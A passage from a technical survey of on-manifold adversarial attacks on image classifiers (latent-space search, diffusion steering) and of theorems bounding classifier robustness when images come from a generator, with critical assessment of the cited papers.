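Each step generates the image g(z + ζ), runs the classifier on it, and backpropagates the loss through the classifier and then the generator. The rest is ordinary PGD, with each entry of ζ limited to at most η in absolute value. Projecting ζ back within this limit is easy because the limit applies directly to the change in the latent code.

The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀv, where v is the gradient with respect to the pixels and J is the generator's Jacobian. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of v that is perpendicular to the generator's surface. On the circle, the Jacobian at (1, 0) is the column (0, 2π), so the gradient with respect to the code depends on how the classifier responds to movement round the circle, not outwards.

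Stutz and colleagues took up to 40 steps per image, stopped as soon as the label changed and repeated the search from five random starting perturbations. They used a separate decoder for each class, which kept the class fixed, but they did not limit the change in the pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* describes the same attack with a generator that takes the class as an input. Its latent budgets depended on the quality of the generated images. For adversarial training they were 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. These budgets have no common scale, so accuracies under latent attack are hard to compare between datasets.

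One could instead run an ordinary pixel attack and then replace the result with the nearest image that the generator can produce. Stutz and colleagues tried this on synthetic letters, whose exact generator they knew. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the replacement would have undone most of the attacks.

### Inversion error

The attacker first needs a code for the original image. A VAE's encoder supplies one directly, and Stutz and colleagues used encoders of this kind. For a GAN, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate network, an inverter, to map images to codes. They penalised it for errors in reproducing real images and in recovering the codes of generated ones. The attacker can also start from a random code z and use gradient descent to reduce the pixel distance between g(z) and x, as Zhang and colleagues did for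 MNIST digits.

None of these methods usually reproduces the image exactly. The difference between g(z) and x is the inversion error, and it becomes part of the final change:

g(z + ζ) − x = [g(z + ζ) − g(z)] + [g(z) − x]

The attack produces the first bracket, while the second exists before the attack begins. If the classifier already mislabels g(z), a search can report success with ζ = 0, and a poor generator makes the classifier look vulnerable. An evaluation can reduce this effect by excluding images whose g(z) is already mislabeled and measuring pixel distances from g(z). This doesn't remove the effect entirely, because g(z) may be closer than x to the classifier's boundary.

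For a linear generator, one can calculate the error from encoding and decoding an image exactly. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* analyses a model that keeps the q directions in which the data vary most and treats the rest as noise with variance σ². Along a kept direction in which the data have variance λ, encoding and decoding multiplies an image's distance from the mean by 1 − σ²/λ. Along the other directions, it removes all variation. With λ = 4 and σ² = 1, an image that was 2 units from the mean ends up 1.5 units from it. The image therefore moves towards the average and loses detail before any attack. The error is zero only if the data lie entirely within the q kept directions.

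Inversion error can also use up a pixel budget. Zhang and colleagues studied 32×32 images generated by BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, with L2 budgets of 1, 2 and 3. When the budget was small, gradient descent on the code failed to find even a starting image within it, although an exact code existed for each test image because the generator had made it. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from the codes they had recorded when generating the images. This isn't possible for photographs, which have no recorded codes.

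### A pixel budget on the generated image

Zhang and colleagues wanted in-distribution adversarial examples within a pixel distance ε of the original:

minimise loss(f(g(z)), y) subject to ‖g(z) − x‖₂ ≤ ε

The loss in this formula is small when the classifier is wrong. The class y is an input to the generator and stays fixed throughout the search.

When a step exceeds the budget, ordinary PGD shrinks the perturbation until it fits, which works because the permitted images form a ball. In a search over codes, the permitted codes are those whose images fall inside the ball, and they can form a set of almost any shape. On the circle, with a budget of 0.5 around (1, 0), the permitted codes are those within about 0.08 of a whole number, so they form infinitely many separate intervals. For a deep network, no formula gives the nearest permitted code. Clipping the pixels doesn't help, because the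 generator usually cannot produce the clipped image.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the constraint with a weighted sum:

minimise ‖g(z) − x‖₂ + λ · loss(f(g(z)), y)

A larger λ puts more weight on fooling the classifier and less on staying close to the original. The right balance differs from image to image, so they searched for it. They started at λ = 1, lowered λ after a success to look for a closer adversarial image, and raised it after a failure. For example, if λ = 1 succeeded and λ = 0.5 failed, they would try 0.75 next. They used five rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. After the search, they applied the budget by discarding every adversarial image farther than ε from the original.

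This search can fail in more ways than ordinary PGD. Zhang and colleagues identify two, a bad starting code and an unsuitable λ. A high score from this method is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same score from a well-tested pixel attack.

### Sampling around the code

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the classifier. The search by Zhao and colleagues needs only the labels it returns, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as the random forest (a set of decision trees) that they attacked. They looked for the code nearest to the original's code whose image receives a different label:

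minimise ‖z̃ − z‖ subject to f(g(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

Their basic algorithm draws 5,000 random codes close to z, generates an image from each and runs the classifier on all of them. If no label changes, it widens the search range by 0.01 and draws again. Once some labels change, it keeps the nearest code to z that changed the label. A faster version begins with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it by bisection, sampling more densely as it goes. It ran about four times as fast with similar results.

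The distance found is an upper bound on the smallest latent distance and can be much larger than it. The latent codes for handwritten digits had 64 numbers, enough for random sampling to miss nearby misclassified points, as it does in pixel space. If the classifier's boundary is flat and one unit from z, the basic algorithm with 5,000 samples per round would typically first cross it about two units from z, whereas a gradient method could move straight toward it.

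The search minimises the change in the code, with no upper limit on it, and does not constrain the change in pixels. The true label can also change, because Zhao and colleagues trained the GAN on unlabelled images and counted any change in the classifier's label as a success. In one experiment, with a classifier that distinguished churches from towers, the search changed the label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one case, turning a tree into a tower. A person might well agree with the classifier's new label for some of these pictures.

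The condition compares the classifier's label for the generated image with its label for the original photograph, so inversion error can count as success here too. If the classifier gives g(z) and x different labels, the search stops almost immediately and returns a tiny latent distance.

### Keeping to the main directions of variation

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* also proposes an attack that needs no learned generator. It uses the covariance matrix of the training images in the original's class, which records how their pixel values vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the images vary most. If these eigenvectors are the rows of a matrix A, the attacker solves

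maximise loss(f(x + Aᵀζ), y) subject to ‖ζ‖₂ ≤ ε

The rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, so the pixel change Aᵀζ has the same L2 norm as ζ. A single L2 budget therefore limits the change in both coordinates and pixels, and the attacker can return to the budget by shrinking ζ. This wouldn't work for an L∞ budget, where finding the nearest permitted ζ is a separate optimisation problem. The attacker adds the change to the original image, so there is no inversion error.

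On CIFAR-10, the paper varies the number of permitted directions from 500 to 3,000, out of 3,072. With all 3,072, the method is ordinary PGD. To compare on-manifold with off-manifold changes at the same budget, the paper repeats the attack using the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. This is fairer than comparing a latent attack with a pixel attack, because both versions have the same norm and the same number of directions.

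The attack's directions match the manifold only roughly, though. The paper justifies the method as a first-order approximation to the function that generates the data. Such an approximation would use the Jacobian at the original image, which differs from image to image, while this attack uses the same directions for every image in a class. On a curved surface the difference can be large. For example, points spread evenly round a circle vary equally in every direction, so their covariance matrix does not show which directions follow the circle and which leave it. The attack also uses 500 directions, far more than the 100 latent numbers of a typical GAN for CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues used a more local approximation, the flat space through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours in the training data, but only to measure how far adversarial images lay from the manifold, not to search for them.

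### Changing an autoencoder's latent array

The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion can encode and decode almost any photograph, so an attacker does not need to train a generator. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph into the autoencoder's latent array, change the array by gradient steps and decode it. They optimise against one classifier and then test whether the resulting images also fool others.

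They set a pixel budget of 16/255 under the L∞ norm. Like Zhang and colleagues, they could not project onto it, so they added a penalty to the objective:

minimise −loss(f(g(z)), y) + 10 · (average overshoot)

The overshoot of a pixel value is the amount by which its change exceeds 16/255, or zero if it doesn't. The search computes the loss on randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact resolution. It also smooths the change in the array at regular intervals.

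The penalty is soft. If one pixel value in a hundred exceeds the budget by 0.1, about 25 brightness steps, the average overshoot is 0.001 and the penalty is only 0.01, which a small gain in the loss would outweigh. The published algorithm doesn't clip the decoded image before returning it, so the result can exceed the budget. The autoencoder's reconstruction error also counts towards the overshoot, because the search compares the decoded image with the original photograph.

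Shaar and colleagues describe the resulting changes as smooth, mostly low-frequency and aligned with the natural image distribution. Their frequency analysis supports the first two claims but is weak evidence for the third. The attack does not use the diffusion model, and Xu and colleagues found that the decoder alone can produce invalid images.

### Steering a diffusion model

An attacker can also search without starting from an original image. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN that generates images of a chosen class, and searched its latent space for images that were likely under the GAN but that the classifier mislabelled. They set no norm limit on these images, which later papers call unrestricted adversarial examples.

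Diffusion models offer another way to do this, because they build an image over many steps and an attacker can intervene at each one. At every step the model estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the current noisy image rises fastest. Ordinary classifier guidance adds the gradient of a classifier to the score to steer the image towards a chosen class. The adversarial version asks the diffusion model for the true class y and adds the gradient of the classifier under attack towards a wrong label y′:

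guided score = score for class y + s · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

Here x_t is the noisy image at time t and s is the guidance strength. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, apply a push of this kind after each denoising step. After generating an image, they also use the classifier's gradient to adjust the starting noise, then generate again. Their method has no norm limit, but it can copy the most important regions of a reference photograph into the generated image.

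Most classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so their gradients are unreliable during early steps. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) therefore run the classifier on the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image. They also found that images made with and without plain adversarial guidance were nearly identical, differing only by a small pixel perturbation. Their explanation is that the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural images while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region with the wrong label, which often lies imperceptibly close to natural images. If they are right, a search with no norm limit can still end up with an ordinary adversarial example.

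Collins and colleagues make two changes to avoid this. They average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens the fine noise patterns that work only at one exact alignment. They also steer the diffusion model towards a prompt that names both classes. To make the classifier call a burger a banana, for example, they add the prompt "banana and burger". This puts visible features of the wrong class into the picture, so human judges have to decide whether it still shows a burger.

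### How far steering departs from the model's distribution

Without an original image there is no perturbation to measure, but one can measure how much the steering changes what the diffusion model generates. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero if they are identical. The paper applies it to the whole path from noise to image.

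Consider one small step of length Δt. The unsteered model draws the next image from a Gaussian with variance g²Δt, where g (here a number and not the generator) sets the amount of noise. Steering by a vector u shifts the mean of that Gaussian by g·u·Δt and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here gives ½‖u‖²Δt. Adding up the steps gives

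KL(steered paths, unsteered paths) = ½ · E ∫ ‖u‖² dt

This is an upper bound on the divergence between the two distributions of finished images. Under further assumptions, it also bounds the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better).

Lee and colleagues then ask which part of the classifier's gradient w does the damage. Moving along the score s changes the probability of the current image, while moving perpendicular to it does not, at least for small moves. Their method removes the part of w along s:

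u = w − (⟨w, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

It then rescales u to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen step size and adds it to the image after the ordinary denoising step. On 100 ImageNet classes, the strongest plain guidance tested gave an FID of 69.37, against 44.89 for this method at the same step size. Both fooled the classifier almost every time. At each method's best step size, the FID was 34.66 for plain guidance and 33.90 for this method, a difference too small to mean much with 1,300 images per setting.

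However, the method does not preserve the distribution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that removing the component along the score only approximates the exact condition. In a two-dimensional isotropic Gaussian, for example, the score always points to the centre, so a perpendicular push moves points around circles. If every point moves towards the right-hand side of its circle, the points crowd together there, and the distribution changes even though no push had a component along the score.

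Steering that leaves the distribution of finished images unchanged cannot raise an attack's success rate, because that rate is the share of finished images that the classifier mislabels, which depends only on their distribution. If one in a thousand unsteered images fools the classifier, any steering that always succeeds must have a KL divergence from the unsteered distribution of at least ln 1000, or about 6.9. Generating images normally and keeping only those that fool the classifier reaches this minimum without steering, but takes about a thousand images per success.

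The formula for the KL divergence also doesn't apply in practice, because the method adds each push after the denoising step and not as part of it. Lee and colleagues instead report half the sum of the squared pushes, but they compute it from the lengths before rescaling, so it doesn't measure how far the pushes moved the image. The model also never denoises the last push, for the same reason that the formula doesn't apply.

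For these outputs, "on-manifold" can again only mean probable under the unsteered model. Random noise at each step gives every possible array some probability, however tiny, so no sharp boundary separates on-manifold images from the rest. KL divergence and FID describe a whole set of images, so a low value of either does not show that a particular adversarial image is probable under the unsteered model.

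### The searches compared

| Search | Starting point | Size it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent PGD (Stutz and colleagues) | Code of the original | Change in the code | Change in the pixels; also the true label, if one generator covers all classes |
| Weighted sum with binary search (Zhang and colleagues) | Code of the original | L2 change in the pixels, checked after the search | Change in the code |
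| Sampling around the code (Zhao and colleagues) | Code of the original | None, but it keeps the smallest change in the code that it finds | Change in the pixels and the true label |
| Eigenspace attack (*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*) | The original image | L2 change in the pixels | Distance from the curved surface |
| Latent array with a penalty (Shaar and colleagues) | Latent array of the original | L∞ change in the pixels, not guaranteed | How probable the array is |
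| Guided diffusion (Huang and Tang; Collins and colleagues) | Random noise | None | Distance from any original, and how probable the image is |
| Guided diffusion without the part along the score (Lee and colleagues) | Random noise | Length of each push | The remaining shift in the distribution |

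## Proofs that limit robustness when images come from a generator

A search for adversarial examples tests one classifier at a time, but Fawzi and colleagues proved a limit on the robustness of every classifier when images come from a smooth generator with standard Gaussian latent codes. The limit holds however the classifier works, because the proof relies on how a Gaussian spreads its probability over latent space.

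### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Take any set A of codes and expand it by adding every code within distance t of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, gives a minimum probability for the expanded set. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below u. If A has probability Φ(a), then

probability of A expanded by t ≥ Φ(a + t)

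The two sides are equal when A is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. If A contains all codes whose first number is below a, the expanded set contains all codes whose first number is below a + t, which has probability Φ(a + t). Any other shape with the same starting probability gains at least as much probability. A set made of many scattered pieces can gain far more, because every piece expands.

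For example, a set that holds half of the probability has a = 0. Since Φ(2) = 0.977, at least 97.7% of codes lie in the set or within a distance of 2 from it, regardless of the set's shape or the number of dimensions.

### From labels to a limit on latent robustness

The generator and the classifier together give every code a label, namely the classifier's label for g(z). For each class i, let A be the set of codes with any other label, and write its probability as Φ(aᵢ). When A expands by t, the codes that join it are the codes of class i within t of a differently labelled code. By the inequality, their probability is at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ). No code has two labels, so one can add up the classes:

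share of codes whose label changes within latent distance t ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)]

Suppose a classifier gives ten labels equally often. For each class i, the other nine have a combined probability of 0.9, which is Φ(1.28). The codes within 0.16 of those nine classes have probability at least Φ(1.44) = 0.925, so at least 2.5% of all codes belong to class i and lie within 0.16 of another label. Over the ten classes, this adds up to at least 25% of all codes. With d = 100 the typical code has length 10, so the normalised distance is 0.016, the figure that Fawzi and colleagues report.

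The limit depends on how often the classifier uses each label. A classifier that calls every image a cat never changes its label, so the formula correctly gives zero for the fraction of codes that are sure to be relabelled. More classes make the limit tighter. With equal classes, the move that is sure to relabel a quarter of the codes is 0.32 for two classes, 0.16 for ten and 0.084 for a thousand.

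If no class has more than half of the probability, a simpler formula also holds:

share ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−t²/2)

At t = 2 this gives 83%. The simpler formula is much weaker for small moves, and below t = 0.67 its value is negative, so it gives no information.

### The role of the latent dimension

Neither formula depends on the dimension d. A Gaussian code has a standard deviation of 1 along any direction, whatever the value of d, so a flat boundary through the centre of latent space is within a distance of 2 of about 95% of codes. The typical length of a code grows roughly as √d, so a move of the same size is a smaller fraction of that length when d is larger.

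| Latent move | Relabelled, two equal classes | Relabelled, ten equal classes | Share of typical code length, d = 100 | Share of typical code length, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | at least 13% | at least 25% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | at least 38% | at least 63% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | at least 68% | at least 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | at least 95% | at least 99.5% | 20% | 2% |

The guarantee is therefore weakest for generators whose codes contain few numbers. The ten-number codes that Stutz and colleagues used have a typical length of about 3.1, so a move of 2 is 65% of that length. A change that large produces a different picture, and the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that withstands all smaller changes for many images.

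A classifier with two classes can reach the limit exactly if its boundary is flat in latent space, but one with three or more can't, because each class would have to be a half-space, and three or more half-spaces cannot divide a space without overlapping or leaving gaps. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the most robust classifiers have boundaries that are flat in latent space, although the same boundaries may be strongly curved in pixel space.

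They give the example of a checkerboard, which divides latent space into unit cubes and gives neighbouring cubes opposite labels. With d = 100, at least 63% of codes lie within 0.01 of a code with the other label, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary through the centre. A classifier with many disconnected regions for each label can therefore be far less robust than the theorem's upper limit.

### From latent distance to pixels

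Multiplying an upper bound on latent distance by the generator's Lipschitz constant L gives an upper bound on pixel distance. If a quarter of the codes have a differently labelled code within 0.16, then a quarter of the images have a differently labelled image within 0.16 · L. Because the generator can produce that second image, the result limits in-distribution robustness, and unconstrained robustness cannot be larger.

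Whether a perturbation of 0.16 · L is small depends on how long the images are. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals the average length of a code, which gives a typical image a length of at least √(d − 1). As long as no class exceeds half of the images, a perturbation of 2L is enough to change the label of more than 80% of them. That perturbation is small relative to the images only when L is much smaller than √d.

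L must also be at least S/√d, where S is the root-mean-square distance between the images and their average, because a generator that stretched codes less could not spread its images that far. A pixel move of 2L is therefore at least 2/√d times S, the same fraction as for the latent move. So when the code is short, the pixel guarantee is weak too, however smooth the generator is.

A deep generator's largest stretch may be enormous and occur at latent codes that rarely come up, so Fawzi and colleagues leave out the share of codes around which the generator stretches most. At a latent distance of 0.5, for example, the theorem covers at least 62.6% of codes with ten equal classes. After discarding the 37.6% with the most stretch, it still covers at least 25% of all codes. For SVHN, they drew 100 codes and ran 1,000 gradient steps from each to find the most different image within the allowed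 latent distance. Gradient steps may stop short of the true maximum, so the resulting limit on robustness can be somewhat too strict.

### The nearest-point classifier

The theorem limits unconstrained robustness only through in-distribution robustness, and the circle example showed that the two can be very far apart for a given classifier. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no such gap is necessary. Starting from any classifier f, they build a new one that replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce and then applies f:

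f̃(x) = f(g(z\*)), where z\* minimises ‖g(z) − x‖

f̃ gives generated images the same labels as f does, so the two classifiers have the same accuracy and in-distribution robustness on those images. The unconstrained robustness of f̃ is at least half of its in-distribution robustness.

To prove the bound, let x be a generated image, let x′ be any image that f̃ labels differently, and let x\* be the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, x\* is at least as close to x′ as x is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x\* is then at most twice the distance from x to x′. Because x\* has a different label from x, it is at least r_in(x) away from x. The distance from x to x′ is therefore at least r_in(x)/2.

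On the circle, the classifier with the radius rule had an unconstrained distance of 0.05 and an in-distribution distance of 1.41. The nearest-point version removes the rule's effect by moving (1.05, 0) back to (1, 0) and labelling it A. The nearest point labelled B is 1 away from (1, 0), about 0.71 of the in-distribution distance.

For the best possible classifiers, the limits on the two pixel distances therefore differ by at most a factor of two, so a proof that limits one also limits the other to within that factor. The construction assumes an exact search for the nearest generated image. In practice, this search requires inverting the generator for every input, which introduces errors.

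### Shared perturbations and imperfect generators

The same argument covers two classifiers at once. Suppose f and h disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, and no class of f has a probability above ½ − δ. The share of images that have a perturbation changing both labels is then at least the simpler formula's value minus 2δ. If each classifier has an error rate of 5%, they disagree on at most 10% of images, so at a latent distance of 2 the share is at least 83% − 20% = 63%. The two new labels need not match. This offers one explanation for why an attack on one network often works on another, known as transfer, but it doesn't show how to find the shared perturbation.

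Real photographs do not come from a GAN, so Fawzi and colleagues also treat generators that only approximate the distribution of real images. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated images must move for their distribution to match the real one. If that distance is at most δ, the average unconstrained robustness on real images is at most the generator's limit plus δ. For a generator with Lipschitz constant L, this bound is 0.47 · L + δ with ten equal classes and 0.28 · L + δ with a thousand.

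The extra term δ is in the same units as the perturbation, so a generator whose images are off by 3 units on average adds 3 to the limit, which may be more than the perturbations of interest. The generator therefore has to approximate real photographs very closely before the theorem gives a useful limit for them. The paper's measurements avoid this problem because they use only generated images.

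### How close real networks come

Fawzi and colleagues trained a GAN with d = 100 on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers in which the task is to read the central digit. They searched for label changes with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier's boundary as flat and steps towards it. The table gives the normalised distance within which a quarter of generated images change label. The numbers in the rows marked "limit" come from the theorem.

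| Classifier | Error rate | Latent | In-distribution | Unconstrained | In-distribution ÷ unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: limit for any classifier | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 | – |
| SVHN: LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 | 8.5 |
| SVHN: ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 | 2.8 |
| SVHN: ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10: limit for any classifier | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
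| CIFAR-10: VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 4.2 |

In latent space, the networks come fairly close to the limit, which is about 2.5 times the measured distance on SVHN and 4 to 6 times on CIFAR-10. The limit is 11 to 21 times the measured distance for in-distribution pixel perturbations and up to 500 times for unconstrained ones. An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, so the real gaps may be larger.

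The proved limit is looser in pixel space than in latent space, and much of the extra looseness comes from the smoothness step, which converts latent distance to pixel distance. On SVHN, the limit rises 22-fold from latent to pixel distance, from 0.016 to 0.36, while the distances measured for the networks rise about fivefold. On CIFAR-10, the limit rises sixfold and the measured distances about twofold. The proof allows for the direction in which the generator stretches distances most, but the label changes that DeepFool found evidently lie in directions that it stretches less.

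The last column shows how much each network could gain from the nearest-point construction, which guarantees a ratio of at most 2. The ratio falls from 8.5 to 2.2 on SVHN as the networks get deeper, and Fawzi and colleagues suggest that more complex classifiers approach the factor of two. The CIFAR-10 networks do not support this, since the Wide ResNet is more accurate than the other ordinary network but has a larger ratio, and only adversarial training brings the ratio down to about 4.

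### A separate generator for each class

A single generator that covers all ten classes has codes for horses and deer in one connected space, so the label must change somewhere between them. Zhang and colleagues studied conditional generators, which in effect have a separate generator gᵢ for each class, so no path through latent space leads from one class to another. To make an image, one picks class i with probability pᵢ and then draws a Gaussian code for gᵢ.

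The proof by label changes fails here. A classifier that labels every output of the horse generator "horse" never changes its label in that latent space, so there is no second region to expand. Zhang and colleagues expand the classifier's mistakes instead. Let eᵢ be the classifier's error rate on class i. In that class's latent space, the codes of mislabelled images form a set with probability eᵢ, and the isoperimetric inequality gives the minimum probability of codes near it:

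share of images within ε of a mislabelled image ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Lᵢ is a local Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz bound only has to hold within a small latent distance, and it may fail for a share δ of latent codes. The generator for the original image's class also produces the mislabelled image, so the true label stays the same as long as that generator produces images of its class.

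Suppose the error rate is 5% in every class and ε/L = 1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, and Φ(−0.64) = 0.26, so at least 26% of images lie within ε of a mistake. No classifier with that error rate can have a robust accuracy above about 74%. If the error rate is zero, Φ⁻¹ is minus infinity and the formula gives no limit. The theorem therefore constrains only classifiers that already make errors, by setting a minimum on the share of images that lie close to one.

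The result depends mostly on ε/L. Zhang and colleagues estimated L for two conditional GANs, one for MNIST digits and the other, BigGAN, for ten ImageNet classes such as airliner, tabby cat and pirate ship, with BigGAN's images reduced to 32×32. The estimates range from about 8 to 15 across the classes, with the digits at the lower end. An unconditional GAN trained on MNIST had an L of 27, as expected, because images differ more between classes than within one.

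They report that when L is 27 and ε is below 3, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues limits robustness only to a value above 100%, which is vacuous. This must come from one of the theorem's simplified forms, because the sum over classes is always positive and so keeps the limit below 100%. At ε = 3, the sum implies that at least 18% of images change label, so at most 82% keep theirs. This figure is still a different kind of measure from the conditional one, because many of the label changes it counts may be real changes from one digit to another.

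### Permitted and achieved robustness

To compare the limit with what training achieves, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images and attacked them with PGD under L2 budgets. They trained with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. The table gives the better of the two results.

| Generated dataset | L2 distance ε | Permitted by the theorem | Best achieved |
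|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

For the ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues assumed a clean error rate of at least 15%, close to that of the best classifier they trained. This assumption alone limits robust accuracy to 85%. At distance 2, the theorem lowers this limit by only about three more points, while the actual classifiers lose more than thirty points of accuracy. By this calculation, the geometry of the latent space accounts for very little of the vulnerability found with PGD.

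The 81.8% limit assumes an error rate of at least 15% in every class. A classifier with the same overall error rate could make all its mistakes in a couple of classes, so that fewer correctly classified images are near a mistake. For that case, the formula gives a limit of about 84.6%.

The estimate of L also makes the limit too low. For each of 1,000 codes, Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 random points within a latent distance of 0.5 and recorded the largest stretch. Random directions rarely line up with the one that stretches most. Suppose a generator with 120 latent numbers stretches one direction by a factor of 30 and all the others by a factor of 5. The best-aligned of 2,000 random directions would have a component of only about 0.32 along the first, so the largest recorded stretch would be about 11 instead of 30.

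If the true L is larger than the estimate, errors need not spread as fast as the calculation assumes, and the true limit is higher. With L = 30 instead of 15, the limit at distance 2 would rise from 81.8% to 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of L is too low. A better estimate would widen the large gap they found, but the underestimate means that 81.8% is not a proven upper limit.

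Either a loose theorem or poor training could explain the gap. To separate the two, they prove that, among classifiers with at least a given error rate, the best achievable robust accuracy equals the best achievable in-distribution robust accuracy. Given any classifier, one can define a second that gives the same labels on generated images and the correct label everywhere else. The second classifier has the same in-distribution robustness and makes no mistakes off the manifold for an attacker to use.

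The in-distribution robustness of any trained classifier is therefore a lower bound on the robustness that is possible. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the latent search described in the previous section and found it much higher than the unconstrained robustness of the same classifiers, and close to the theoretical limit on the ImageNet classes. The search can miss adversarial examples, so the measured value may be too high. The hypothetical classifier also has to classify every image off the manifold correctly, and the proof gives no method for training one.

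### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Without further assumptions, theorems of this kind don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable, though they have led to such claims. A theorem about label changes applies equally to a perfect classifier and to a person, and for them it describes only how close images of different true classes are to each other.

Fawzi and colleagues apply this consequence in reverse. If people are hard to fool with small perturbations, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional code. They see no contradiction at d = 100, where the distances are large enough. They also point out that the argument does not apply to conditional generators, because these count as non-smooth.

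The distances are large. On SVHN the limit is over a third of an image's L2 norm, which anyone would notice. For CIFAR-10, a tenth of an image's norm is an L2 distance of roughly 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the generator encodes colours from −1 to 1 as GANs of this type usually do. The standard L2 budget on RobustBench is 0.5, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier that withstands every perturbation of the size that benchmarks test.

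Other proofs work in pixel space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, sort these proofs by how they define an adversarial example. Proofs based on the error region apply only to classifiers that already make mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) count label changes as adversarial, so their theorem also covers perfect classifiers, if no class packs its images too densely into a small part of pixel space. Pal and colleagues (2023) proved a partial converse. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows, and one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

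Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the condition on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. In every class they report, λ was at least 0.66, and it rose with resolution. The average for the seed photographs went from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. With a λ of 0.66, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives a meaningful bound only when the mean squared change exceeds about 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel. This means a typical change of nearly half the range in every value. In most cases, their attacks needed mean squared changes of a ten-thousandth or less.

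The boxes may be too small, because most of their images were altered copies of a limited number of originals, such as 300 photographs for each kind of seed. But λ would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for the theorem to cover perturbations that small.

Attacks nevertheless became easier relative to the L2 length of the images as resolution rose, although the L2 distance they required grew. For each dataset and resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 16 models and used the most robust one. Going from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels cut the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and over 20-fold for generated pictures. Because the mean is taken per value and the larger images have 39 times as many values, the L2 length of the required change still grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while the length of the images grew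 about sixfold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the data or the design of neural networks.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls a related result for data on a high-dimensional sphere "a warning about geometry", but does not take it as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Zhao also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough data would identify it, but no algorithm of a certain broad type can find it efficiently. The difficulty of this search is another possible reason that trained classifiers are less robust than the geometry allows.

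Zhang and colleagues show that one upper limit on robustness lies far above what classifiers achieve on images from two GANs. This suggests that these theorems do not explain the failures of current classifiers at the perturbation sizes in common use. But the paper goes too far in the opposite direction when it concludes that the claimed inevitability does not apply to real image distributions. A limit that high does not show whether better classifiers exist, and the paper's lower bound from in-distribution robustness rests on a search that may miss examples.

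### Robust accuracy in 2026

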